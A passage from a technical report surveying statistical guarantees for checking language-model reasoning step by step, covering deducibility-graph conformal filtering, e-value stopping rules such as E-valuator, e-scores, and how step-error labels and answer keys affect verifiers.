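| 8 | So $p+q=-8.5$ | no | deleted | deleted |

Step 7 fails to subtract 5, and $q$ should be $-21.5$. Both filters remove the two wrong steps. But the claim-by-claim filter also removes step 2, so step 3 sets the slope equal to an expression that no earlier step in the output introduces. Every remaining claim is true, so the output still counts as a success under conformal factuality. Both filters also remove step 4, which does no harm because no remaining step uses it.

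### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles and colleagues define success more strictly. Let $X$ be the question and $C_{\text{true}}$ the knowledge that the reader accepts without argument. An output $(y_1,\dots,y_m)$ is coherently factual if

$$y_i \text{ is deducible from } (y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),\ X \text{ and } C_{\text{true}}\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The definition resembles hard soundness, but it applies to the claims that survive the filter, and people decide what counts as deducible. "Deducible" deliberately has no formal definition, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. The accepted knowledge also depends on the problem. A solution may normally use the fact that $\sqrt2$ is irrational, but not if the task is to prove it. Claims don't have to be relevant, so a true and well-supported digression passes.

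### Deducibility graphs

To avoid deleting a needed step, the filter needs a record of which claims rely on which. In a deducibility graph, each claim is a point, with an arrow to every claim that relies on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it relies on, directly or through other claims. The graph has no cycles, since a cycle would let a claim support itself.

An ideal deducibility graph has an extra point representing the question and the accepted knowledge. Paths from that point lead to every properly supported claim and to no wrong or unsupported ones. Anyone who had this graph could output the reachable claims without calibration, but drawing it requires knowing which claims are correct.

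An approximate deducibility graph leaves out the extra point and records only which claims rely on which. Call a set of claims closed if it includes all the ancestors of its members. The graph must meet two conditions:

1. If a closed set has at least one coherently factual ordering, then every ordering that follows the arrows is coherently factual.
2. If a closed set has no coherently factual ordering, then no larger set that contains it has one.

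Under the first condition, a claim's ancestors are enough to support it. Under the second, adding claims cannot repair a bad set. A graph that meets both conditions always exists, because removing the extra point from an ideal graph produces one. A graph that meets them may contain unnecessary arrows.

This theory assumes that a claim deducible from some claims stays deducible when more good claims are added. This holds in mathematics, where a new theorem never invalidates an old proof, but it can fail in everyday inference. For example, seeing Sarah in running shoes, stretching by the sidewalk, suggests that she is about to go for a run. If she has just come back from one, adding that true claim undermines the inference.

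### Filtering with the graph

The algorithm gives each claim a risk score, which is higher when fewer of five alternative answers contain the claim. It uses each of these scores in turn as a cut-off, selecting the claims that score at or below it and then removing any that depend, directly or indirectly, on an unselected claim. Each resulting set is therefore closed, meaning that it includes every claim its members depend on, and it contains all the sets from lower cut-offs.

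A bus problem adapted from one that Rubin-Toles and colleagues print can be worked by hand. A bus carries 84 passengers, with men and women in the ratio 5:9, and 20 women get off. The task is to find how many men and women remain. Suppose a model writes five claims:

| Claim | Relies on | Risk | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ratio has $5+9=14$ parts | – | 0.4 | yes |
| 2. Each part is $84/14=6$ passengers | 1 | 0.1 | yes |
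| 3. There were $9\times6=56$ women | 2 | 0.6 | no |
| 4. After the stop, $56-20=36$ women remain | 3 | 0.5 | no |
| 5. There are $5\times6=30$ men | 2 | 0.2 | yes |

Claim 1 has a fairly high risk score although it is correct, perhaps because other solutions take the sum for granted. The next table shows which claims survive under three rules:

| Cut-off | Each claim alone | Opening steps only | Graph |
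|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | none | none |
| 0.2 | 2, 5 | none | none |
| 0.4 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 0.6 | all | all | all |

Judging each claim alone at 0.2 leaves a division by 14 with no explanation of the 14. Doing so at 0.5 keeps claim 4, a propagated error. The graph rule removes claim 4, which depends on claim 3, because claim 3 is missing. The graph rule also keeps the number of men, which the prefix rule removes.

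The other two rules are special cases of the graph rule. If the graph has no arrows, the graph rule treats each claim separately. If every claim relies on the one before it, $1\to2\to\dots\to5$, the graph rule can keep only an opening stretch of the trace, as CROP does.

### Calibration and the two bounds

As with CROP, each labelled output has a switch point $b$. Here, $b$ is the lowest cut-off at which the surviving set is not coherently factual. In the bus example, $b=0.6$.

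The algorithm allows as many calibration failures as CROP does. With 50 labelled outputs and $\alpha=0.1$, it allows four, so the cut-off must lie below the fifth-lowest switch point. If that point were 0.55, the algorithm would cut the bus solution at 0.5, leaving claims 1, 2 and 5.

The ranking argument behind CROP's bound then gives

$$\Pr(\text{filtered output is coherently factual})\ge1-\alpha.$$

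The lower bound holds for any graph, even a random one, as long as people label the filtered sets correctly. A bad graph might give a set that is incoherent at one cut-off but coherent again at a higher one, once it includes a missing premise. The switch point marks the first failure even if the set later becomes coherent, which can only make the filter stricter.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also prove an upper bound of $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$, which is about 92% in this example. It limits how far the filter can overshoot its target, and so how many claims it deletes needlessly. The bound requires every graph to meet the two conditions and every unfiltered output to contain an error. The second requirement is unrealistic, but the bound holds approximately if the share of faulty outputs is above $\alpha$.

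### Results on MATH and FELM

The main experiment reused Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 answers to MATH problems, with a calibration set of 50. GPT-4o generated the graphs. A second experiment used word problems from the FELM dataset, but the paper doesn't report its sample size.

On MATH, 28% of the answers contained an error before filtering. Filtering to 90% coherent factuality removed about a fifth of the claims. The abstract gives the share kept as 80% or more, while the results section gives it as "close to 80%". At 85% coherent factuality, the filter kept nearly 90% of claims. At strict targets, the best risk score averaged a claim's own risk with the median risk of its descendants.

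The claim-by-claim filter fell short of its target when people judged its output by coherence. This was expected, since Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated it to a weaker standard. A simple repair is to run that filter and then delete any remaining claim that depends on a removed one. The repaired filter exceeded its target, so for a given $\alpha$ it kept fewer claims than the graph method.

The straight-line graph is the more informative comparison because it is equivalent to keeping a prefix. On MATH, it kept fewer claims than the true graph at most values of $\alpha$. It did better on FELM, where each step seems to build on the one before. The true graph's advantage over a prefix method therefore depends on how much the reasoning branches, and short word problems may branch very little.

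Coherent outputs were also easier to check for errors. GPT-4o misjudged 19% of them, compared with 37% of the outputs filtered claim by claim. At $\alpha=0.1$, 64% of the error-free outputs from each filter still contained a correct final answer.

In another test, GPT-4 received the problem with the filtered output as "starter work" and had to complete the solution. The table shows how often the new solution contained an error:

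| Target error $\alpha$ | No starter work | Claim-by-claim filter | Graph filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 16.6% | 10.9% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 18.8% | 14% |

The gap is widest at the strictest target, probably because a strict claim-by-claim filter removes the most steps that later steps depend on. But the set has only 50 problems, so a 16-point gap is a difference of eight problems.

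### When the graph is wrong

GPT-4o generates each graph from a prompt with two worked examples, and nothing ensures that the graph meets the two conditions. If it doesn't, the lower bound still holds only if people judge every filtered set directly. This can take many labels, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried a method that needs fewer. Annotators judge whether each claim would be true if its ancestors in the graph were true. A set then counts as coherent if it contains all the ancestors of its claims and every claim in it was judged true in this way.

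Mistakes in the graph carry over to these labels. Suppose GPT-4o omitted the arrow from claim 1 to claim 2 in the bus problem. At a cut-off of 0.1, the filter would output claim 2 alone. A reader could object that the 14 is unexplained, which would lower the switch point from 0.6 to 0.1. With these labels, however, claim 2 passes because it is true and has no ancestors in the graph, so the switch point stays at 0.6. A missing arrow can therefore invalidate the guarantee without showing up in the calibration data. An unnecessary arrow is much less serious, because it mostly causes the filter to delete more than it needs to.

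On MATH, the researchers calibrated with the cheaper labels and tested with direct judgments, and the results stayed within both bounds. They also inspected ten of GPT-4o's graphs, and all ten met the conditions, but a sample that small is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about a quarter of all graphs being invalid. Of ten graphs by Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, only four met the conditions. GPT-4o had trouble with long outputs, where a dependency graph would be most useful. On FELM, the researchers had only the cheaper labels and found some miscalibration, which they attribute to either the labels or the graphs. For short biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, because facts about a person's life mostly don't depend on each other.

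In a comparison on ten MATH problems, the filter kept more claims with GPT-4o's graphs than with ideal graphs drawn by hand. GPT-4o also draws arrows between wrong claims, which the theory does not require. The arrow from claim 3 to claim 4 in the bus example is one of these. Without it, claim 4 would enter on its own at 0.5 and lower the switch point. ARES can catch such errors without a graph because it averages over possible sets of premises, but it uses many more queries than the graph method, which needs about eight per problem.

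### Replacing bad steps

Deleting a step leaves a gap that someone has to fill. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) extends the graph method to a system that rewrites its own scientific reasoning. As the model writes each step, the system checks it against rules such as conservation of energy, uses a language model to check that it is consistent with the earlier steps, and compares the text with any equations or images. If the combined risk is too high, the system keeps the accepted steps and generates a new continuation. It adds arrows to the graph as it goes and applies the conformal filter to the result.

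The coverage theorem is a modest extension because the graph is a fixed function of the question and the output, so attaching it to each example preserves exchangeability. But the outputs themselves must be exchangeable, so the calibration outputs must go through the same checking and rewriting as new ones, with the same thresholds. According to a second theorem, all steps before the first rejected one are correct. The proof assumes that every accepted step is valid, so the theorem applies only if the checks never pass a wrong step.

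The results give little evidence that the graph helps. On PhyX, a benchmark of physics problems with images, the system answered 50.1% correctly and 91.7% of its reasoning was scientifically valid, compared with 49.8% and 82.1% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A version without the graph did better on both measures, with 53.1% and 92.1%. On MATH, the full system scored 48.9%, far below DeepSeek-R1's 71.2%.

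### Finding premises without a guarantee

Dependencies can also help find errors without any filtering. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025), a language model lists the premises of each step, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The model then checks each step on its own for calculation errors, and checks it given only its premises for logical errors. A step that passes but has a faulty premise counts as an "accumulation error", which is another term for a propagated error.

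OpenAI's o1-preview labelled every step of the 607 traces in their dataset. Of the 1,505 wrong steps, 741 were propagated errors. This is some evidence that such errors are common and that the benchmarks used to test ARES left many unlabelled, although about a third of the traces contain planted mistakes.

Finding the premises was the easier part. GPT-4o found 94% of them on grade-school problems and 90% on MATH. A trace has about 11 premise links on average, so finding 90% of them means missing about one per trace. Missing a premise in the same way when building a deducibility graph could leave out a needed arrow, unless another path connects the two claims.

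Restricting the context to the premises helped most with propagated errors. On grade-school solutions with wrong answers, the percentage of steps classified correctly was:

| Model and context | Correct steps | New errors | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
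| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |

However, this approach produces more false alarms. On correct solutions to MATH problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% and GPT-4o's from 99% to 92%. *When the Chain Breaks* describes a later system that finds premises in the same way but adds a web search for factual claims, which premises alone cannot settle.

Mukherjee and colleagues give no bound on how many errors their procedure misses, and even with the premises, both models missed more than 40% of propagated errors. Their premise links could still serve as the graph in the conformal filter. The lower bound would then hold no matter how many links were missing, as long as people labelled the filtered outputs directly.

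## Can the check run while the reasoning is still being written?

If a 40-step trace goes wrong at step 3, a filter that certifies only finished traces can't act until the model has written the other 37 steps. Checking after every step could stop such a trace early, but each check is also another chance to stop a good trace by mistake.

### Many checks, many false alarms

Suppose a verifier scores a trace after each step, and a program stops the trace if any score falls below a cut-off. Suppose also that when a trace is heading for a correct answer, each score has a 5% chance of falling below the cut-off. If the scores are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%$ over ten steps and 92% over 50. Scores within a real trace tend to rise and fall together, which makes this increase smaller but doesn't usually remove it.

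Testers can make the same mistake. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a team that watches a reliability dashboard and stops testing as soon as the numbers look good. An ordinary confidence interval is then invalid, because it assumes the number of tests was fixed in advance.

One repair is to allow each of the ten checks only a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. The union bound then guarantees that the total chance is at most 5%, but this requires knowing the maximum length in advance, and each check needs much stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

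Recalibrating the verifier doesn't solve the problem, even with a single check. E-valuator, a December 2025 paper on a monitoring method, revised in May 2026, shows this with a verifier that gives only two scores. Of 100,000 traces, 99,000 score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.5. The scores are perfectly calibrated, so 495 of the low-scoring traces and 500 of the high-scoring ones succeed. A user who wants at most 1% false alarms might stop every trace that scores below 0.01. That stops 495 of the 995 traces that would have succeeded, or about half. The threshold fails because a calibrated score gives the share of low-scoring traces that succeed, while the false alarm rate is the share of successful traces that score low.

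### Betting against a correct answer

E-valuator works with any verifier that scores a trace after each step. It starts from the null hypothesis that the trace will end in a correct answer. When the evidence against this hypothesis is strong enough, E-valuator raises an alarm and stops the trace.

The theory measures evidence against the null hypothesis by the winnings of a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis before each new score. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to profit, so large winnings are evidence that it is false.

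An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. By Markov's inequality, it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time when that hypothesis is true, because otherwise its expected value would exceed 1. A test martingale is the gambler's wealth $M_t$ over time, where $M_0=1$ and, under the null hypothesis, the expected wealth after the next bet always equals the current wealth.

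Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, covers all the checks together:

$$\Pr(M_t\ge1/\alpha\ \text{for some }t)\le\alpha.$$

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. To see why it holds, suppose the gambler quits on reaching $1/\alpha$. If the bets are fair and the gambler can't borrow, no quitting rule can raise the expected wealth above 1. If the gambler reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability $p$, the expected wealth is at least $p/\alpha$, so $p$ is at most $\alpha$. A program can therefore check the wealth after every step and stop at any point.

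*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* checked this by simulating 8,000 streams of 500 agent tasks in which the null hypothesis was true. With $\alpha=0.05$ and six bet sizes, at most 4.71% of streams ever reached 20.

### The density ratio

The gambler still needs a betting strategy. E-valuator compares how likely the scores so far are among failing traces with how likely they are among successful ones:

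$$M_t=\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}{p_{\text{succ}}(S_1,\dots,S_t)}.$$

Each new score multiplies this density ratio by $p_{\text{fail}}(S_t\mid\text{past})/p_{\text{succ}}(S_t\mid\text{past})$. On a successful trace, the expected multiplier is

$$\sum_s p_{\text{succ}}(s\mid\text{past})\,\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s\mid\text{past})}{p_{\text{succ}}(s\mid\text{past})}=\sum_s p_{\text{fail}}(s\mid\text{past})=1,$$

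so the ratio is a test martingale. The scores may depend on one another in any way. No other valid betting strategy makes the logarithm of wealth grow faster, on average, when the trace is failing.

Suppose a verifier's score at each step is either "low" or "high", independently of the others. Low scores make up 20% of the scores on successful traces and 50% on failing ones. A low score then multiplies the wealth by $0.5/0.2=2.5$, and a high one by $0.5/0.8=0.625$. With $\alpha=0.1$ the alarm threshold is 10, so three low scores in a row trigger it ($2.5^3\approx15.6$). Low, low, high, low comes to 9.8 and just misses. Over ten steps, the exact rates are:

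| Alarm threshold | Successful traces stopped | Failing traces stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1% | 54% |
| 6.25 | 8.1% | 69% |

The threshold of 10 from Ville's inequality is stricter than necessary here. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) proves an exact formula for a limited number of steps that explains why. In the example, wealth often jumps well past 10, and gamblers who never reach 10 still hold some money at the end. Both account for part of the expected wealth of 1. A threshold of 6.25 would also meet the 10% target and catch more failing traces.

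### Estimating the ratio

In practice nobody knows the two distributions, so E-valuator estimates their ratio from labelled traces. The only label it needs is whether the final answer was correct. For each step $t$, it trains a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict success from the scores so far. If the classifier's prediction is $\hat g_t$ and a fraction $\hat\pi$ of all traces succeed, Bayes' rule gives

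$$\hat M_t=\frac{1-\hat g_t}{\hat g_t}\cdot\frac{\hat\pi}{1-\hat\pi}.$$

If 80% of traces succeed but the classifier gives this one a 40% chance, the estimate is $(0.6/0.4)\times(0.8/0.2)=6$.

Ville's inequality may not hold for an estimated ratio, because the bets may no longer be fair. Suppose the classifier in the two-score example estimates that 15% of successful traces' scores are low, when the true rate is 20%. The multipliers become 3.33 and 0.59, and their average on successful traces is 1.14. After ten steps the expected wealth is about 3.6 instead of 1, so successful traces can set off the alarm too often.

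### A threshold from each trace's worst moment

E-valuator restores a guarantee by choosing the threshold from data. A trace triggers the alarm at some step exactly when its highest value of $\hat M_t$ exceeds the threshold. Each trace can therefore be reduced to that one number, so repeated checks are no longer a problem.

The method splits the calibration set in half. One half trains the classifiers, and the successful traces in the other half each supply their highest $\hat M_t$. With $n$ such values in increasing order, the threshold is the $k$-th, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

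$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,1-\alpha)\ge k\big)\le\delta.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration draw, the rule stops at most a fraction $\alpha$ of future traces that would have succeeded. This assumes that calibration and future successful traces are drawn independently from the same distribution.

With $\alpha=\delta=0.1$, the method needs at least 22 successful traces to set a finite threshold. With exactly 22, the threshold is the largest of their values. It is too low only if all 22 values fall below the level that 10% of successful traces exceed, which has probability at most $0.9^{22}\approx0.098$. With 21 traces, this bound would be 0.109, which is above $\delta$, so the method sets an infinite threshold and never stops a trace. With 100 successful traces, the threshold is the 95th smallest value.

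This argument works for any running statistic, whether or not it resembles a martingale, so E-valuator's final guarantee doesn't depend on the betting theory. The theory does give a reason to expect the density ratio to catch failing traces quickly.

### Six datasets and three agents

The developers tested E-valuator on three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Two of the three agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools such as search, and each tool call counts as a step. The third, Claude Sonnet 4 (a 2025 model), reasoned step by step. The verifier was either a process reward model or Claude Haiku 3.5, which was asked for a probability of success after each tool call. None of the verifiers was strong, with AUROCs averaged over steps of 0.59 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing.

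E-valuator kept its false alarm rate within the target on all six datasets. The experiments report these results for HotpotQA with a target of 40%:

| Rule | False alarms | Failing traces stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The Ville variant also exceeded its false-alarm target on MATH, MMLU-Pro and AIME, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. Recalibrating the verifier's scores and thresholding them at $\alpha$ did not control false alarms either. A calibrated threshold on the raw scores did control them, but it caught fewer than half as many failing traces as E-valuator, which supports using the density ratio. However, a 40% target is very lenient, because it allows the program to stop up to two in five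 of the traces that would have succeeded.

Stopping traces early saved some computation. On one dataset, E-valuator kept up to 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens. At the setting reported for MATH, accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, which is 86% of the original, with 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would keep 84% of the accuracy on average, so the gain is small. The rival rules needed over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy because they stopped traces later.

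Early warnings may be inherently weak for agents on long tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that signals of a model's uncertainty predict failure poorly until near the end, partly because agents often switch from one line of search to another. Confidence at the final step was 15 percentage points above its earlier average on correct traces and 6 points below it on incorrect ones.

A stopping rule without a guarantee can still be useful. *BAGEN* (2026) tested newer models by stopping each one when it predicted that it could not finish the task within its budget. This saved 28 to 64% of the tokens on failed traces and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 points. GPT-5.2 saved the most but also had the highest false-alarm rate, at 6.6%. The user has to measure these rates and cannot set them in advance.

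### What swapping the hypotheses would bound

E-valuator bounds how often the program wrongly stops a trace that would have succeeded. It does not bound how often the program misses an unsound step, so a program that never stopped a trace would meet the guarantee. On HotpotQA, 22% of failing traces ran to the end. A trace with a bad step and a correct final answer counts as a success, so stopping it would be a false alarm. An alarm can also occur without a bad step. On MATH, many alarms came after the first step, when a low score may only mean that the problem looks hard.

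A user who wants to avoid accepting wrong answers could swap the hypotheses. The null hypothesis would be that the trace will end in a wrong answer, and the statistic would be $p_{\text{succ}}/p_{\text{fail}}$. In the two-score example, a high score would multiply the wealth by 1.6 and a low one by 0.4, so five high scores in a row would suffice to accept a trace at $\alpha=0.1$ ($1.6^5\approx10.5$). If the ratio is estimated, the threshold would come from its highest values on *failed* calibration traces.

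The swapped rule would accept at most 10% of failing traces. Like CROP's bound, this guarantee would not limit the share of errors among the traces it accepts.

Even then the guarantee would concern final answers. A step-level guarantee needs the null hypothesis that the trace so far contains an unsound step, and calibration traces on which someone has marked the first unsound step. These labels are harder to get than correct answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on the exact first wrong step only 43% of the time.

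Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, use labels of this kind from ProcessBench to score every prefix of a trace. Let $f$ be any non-negative measure of how correct a prefix looks, such as the odds implied by a process reward model. For each of $n$ calibration traces, let $f_i^*$ be the highest $f$ among its incorrect prefixes, or 0 if it has none. The e-score of a new prefix is

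$$s=\frac{f+\sum_{i=1}^n f_i^*}{(n+1)\,f},$$

and a low score is good. With 99 calibration traces, $\sum f_i^*=30$ and odds of 49 to 1 for the new prefix, $s=79/4900\approx0.016$. One incorrect calibration prefix that the reward model rated 99.9% likely to be correct would add 999 to the sum and raise the score to about 0.22.

If a user accepts only prefixes with $s\le\alpha$, the chance of accepting any incorrect prefix of a new trace is at most $\alpha$. This is because $1/s$ for the incorrect prefix with the smallest $s$ equals $n+1$ times the new trace's share of the total $\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}f_i^*$. If the traces are exchangeable, each has the same expected share, so the expected value of this $1/s$ is at most 1, which makes it an e-value. The guarantee is marginal, like that of CROP. Since $s$ depends only on the calibration traces and the steps written so far, a program could compute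 it as the trace grows, although Dhillon and colleagues tested it on finished traces.

E-scores also let users choose $\alpha$ after seeing the scores. Someone who set $\alpha=0.1$ might notice that the same prefix would have passed at 0.01 and want to quote the stricter figure. Doing so invalidates an ordinary conformal guarantee. With e-scores, if an error counts as $1/\alpha$ for the chosen $\alpha$ and no error counts as 0, the average is still at most 1. Over 100 random splits of ProcessBench, e-scores stayed within this limit, while ordinary conformal scores exceeded it unless they excluded every prefix.

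### Tests that need no labels

In a test based on betting, each bet must be on something that is later revealed. A step's soundness is revealed only if someone labels it, so tests without labels use bets on something else.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a test based on bets about which answer a model will give when it solves the same problem again. Each new answer settles a bet immediately. A reward model chooses the bets, and its mistakes slow the test down but don't affect the guarantee. The test certifies only that the model gives one answer in at least half of its attempts, and that answer may still be wrong.

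Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, use an e-process to monitor a signal within a single trace, such as how long the model's provisional answer has stayed the same. If the signal keeps rising above its slow average, the program stops and returns the current answer. Across three models and four mathematics benchmarks, this gave 56.7% accuracy with at most half the tokens, compared with 54.5% for the best conformal rule and 72.6% with no early stopping. Without needing a calibration set, Ville's inequality bounds the probability of stopping under the null hypothesis that the signal has no upward drift. As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it does not bound the probability that the returned answer is wrong.

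Another option is CUSUM, a standard method for detecting when a signal changes. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses it to decide when reasoning has converged. CUSUM controls the average time until a false alarm. Even with an average of 100 steps, about 18% of 20-step traces would have a false alarm if false alarms were equally likely at every step.

### Inferring hidden correctness

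*Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought* (Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, listed for ICML 2026) treats each step's correctness as a hidden state and estimates it from confidence scores. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which each state depends on the previous one and each score depends on the current state. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) also includes a hidden truth value in its model of a reasoning trace.

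Suppose a step is 95% likely to be correct if the previous step was correct, and always wrong if the previous step was wrong. A correct step gets a high score 90% of the time, and a wrong step gets one 30% of the time. The first three scores are high, low and high. A high score alone would make a step 98% likely to be correct, but the third step is only 84% likely to be correct because the second step scored low.

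The forward-backward algorithm computes these probabilities in two passes. The forward pass uses the scores so far and can run while the model is writing. It gives the second step a probability of 67%. The backward pass adds the later scores, and the high third score raises that probability to 85%.

In this example, a suspected error lowers the probability of every later step, including steps that don't rely on it. ARES avoids this by checking which earlier steps each step relies on. The hidden Markov model needs far less computation, but it treats the trace as a single sequence in which each step depends on the one before it.

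On MATH and GSM8K, the method reduced calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 76% relative to the best simple alternative. It also raised accuracy by 14.7 points while using twice as many tokens. Saravanakumar and colleagues show that their policy for deciding when to reconsider a step beats simple score cut-offs if the assumed probabilities are right. They give no bound on the rate of false alarms or accepted errors. Their probabilities could still be used as the verifier scores in E-valuator or CROP, whose guarantees don't require the hidden Markov model to be correct.

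## Against what standard is a step judged?

CROP, E-valuator and ARES can give different verdicts on the same step. CROP counts a step as wrong if an annotator labelled it wrong. E-valuator judges steps only by whether the trace ends in the right answer, and ARES uses the output of an entailment model. A guarantee can hold even when its standard misses real errors or penalises good steps.

### Labelling the first false step

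Many datasets with step labels rely on readers to mark the first error in each trace, which takes detailed rules. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026), physicists and language models labelled 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions. They marked the earliest step that made a false claim about the problem, about physics or mathematics, or about the trace's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it did not count as an error, but a false claim made along the way did, even if the trace later corrected it or never used it.

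These rules differ from soundness in that they accept a plausible claim with no justification unless it is false. An entailment check would give such a claim a low score, which would count as a false alarm under these labels.

In a pilot, six annotators independently read 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. They named the same first error only 43% of the time, and came within one step 64% of the time. Often, either of two adjacent steps could reasonably be marked as the first error. Suppose step 4 of a solution states that a collision will be treated as elastic, which is wrong, and step 5 gives the matching energy equation. One reader may mark step 4 as a false claim, while another reads it as a plan and marks step 5.

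In the main study, the physicists and the language models agreed on the exact step in 51% of the traces where both named one. Choosing steps at random would have produced 15% agreement. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

Studies of software agents report better agreement, usually as a kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On this scale, 51% agreement where chance would give 15% is about 0.43. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports 0.73 for annotators identifying the critical error in coding traces. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 0.91 on one set of agent traces and 0.67 on a set with longer, more code-heavy traces. But these annotators were looking for the step that caused a failure, which may not be the first false claim. *CodeTracer*'s annotators worked backwards from the failing test. *TRAJDEBUG*'s annotators were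 also given labels suggested by models, which may have drawn them toward the same step.

A conformal bound such as CROP's counts errors using these labels, so if a label is placed one step too late, the "clean" part of the trace will contain a real error.

### What the answer key does to a check

People and models who label steps often have the correct answer in front of them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested how much this helps by giving eight verifiers the same traces with and without it. On the 107 traces that contained an error, the results were:

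| Outcome | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the error | 38.3% | 16.5% |
| Flagged a step before it | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Flagged the right step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Flagged a step after it | 20.9% | 34.7% |

Giving the verifiers the answer cut missed errors by more than half, but late flags increased more than correct flags did. Uncertain labels explain little of the increase in late flags. A looser rule that accepts flags within one step of the label also makes lucky guesses more likely, and after a correction for chance the verifiers did no better under it.

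If a trace ends in the wrong answer, a verifier with the answer key can detect that there is an error somewhere without reading the argument. On such traces, the key raised detection by 30 percentage points. On the 24 traces that reached the right answer despite an error, detection fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance.

The researchers then supplied false answer keys. When the key matched a trace's wrong conclusion, the share of these faulty traces that verifiers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key. Claude Fable 5, the most accurate verifier without a key, flagged 83% of them unaided and 19% with the false key. When a false key contradicted a correct trace, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new flags were on a step in the middle of the reasoning.

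Reference answers are also sometimes wrong by accident. Of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the reference answers for the questions they kept. They also acknowledge that their labellers knew the answers, and so may have missed subtle errors in traces that ended correctly.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

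A checker may flag a step after the one containing the mistake, because the mistake only becomes visible there. A checker that only tests whether each block of reasoning follows from the blocks before it stops at the first block that does not. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* shows that a checker that also tests whether each block supports the next one never stops later than the first checker and sometimes stops earlier.

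Neither stopping point has to be the source of the error. The paper's method, PRO, therefore asks a language model to name up to five blocks that might be the source, rewrites each one, and tests whether the new version fits what comes before and after it. The model then uses these results to compare the candidates and pick one. Without this final comparison, PRO located 45% of first errors on grade-school problems, down from 68%.

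PRO compares better with a forward-only method as problems get deeper. On a summation task with adjustable depth, PRO scored 98.4% and the forward-only method 99.4% at the shallowest setting, but at the deepest PRO scored 56.5% and the forward-only method 46.6%. On medical traces with Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located 40% of first errors and the forward-only method 28%. But PRO also recognised fewer of the correct traces (71% against 82%), so part of its gain comes from flagging errors more often.

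Checks that run while the model is writing can't read ahead, since the later blocks don't exist yet. In the physics study, verifiers given one step at a time located the error in 20% of faulty traces, compared with 26% when they were given the whole trace. The verifiers given one step at a time also made a separate decision at every step, which may explain part of the difference.

### Scoring a step by what happens next

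Expert labels are expensive, so many process reward models learn from automatic ones. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) popularised the approach. A language model, the completer, finishes the solution $K$ times from a given step, and a program compares the final answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$ with the correct answer $a^*$. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual labels for step $t$:

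$$\hat y_t^{\text{soft}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1(a_k=a^*),\qquad \hat y_t^{\text{hard}}=\max_k\,\mathbf 1(a_k=a^*).$$

The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if any of them does.

Both labels measure the chance of later success, which depends on the completer as well as on the step. Step 3 of the faulty fraction trace from the start of this report copies 2/5 as 3/5. A good completer might correct the error from the problem statement and answer 14. If each continuation has a 10% chance of doing this, eight continuations give the wrong step a hard label of 1 with probability $1-0.9^8\approx57\%$. Sixteen continuations raise that to 81%, so sampling more makes the hard label less reliable here. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes this failure.

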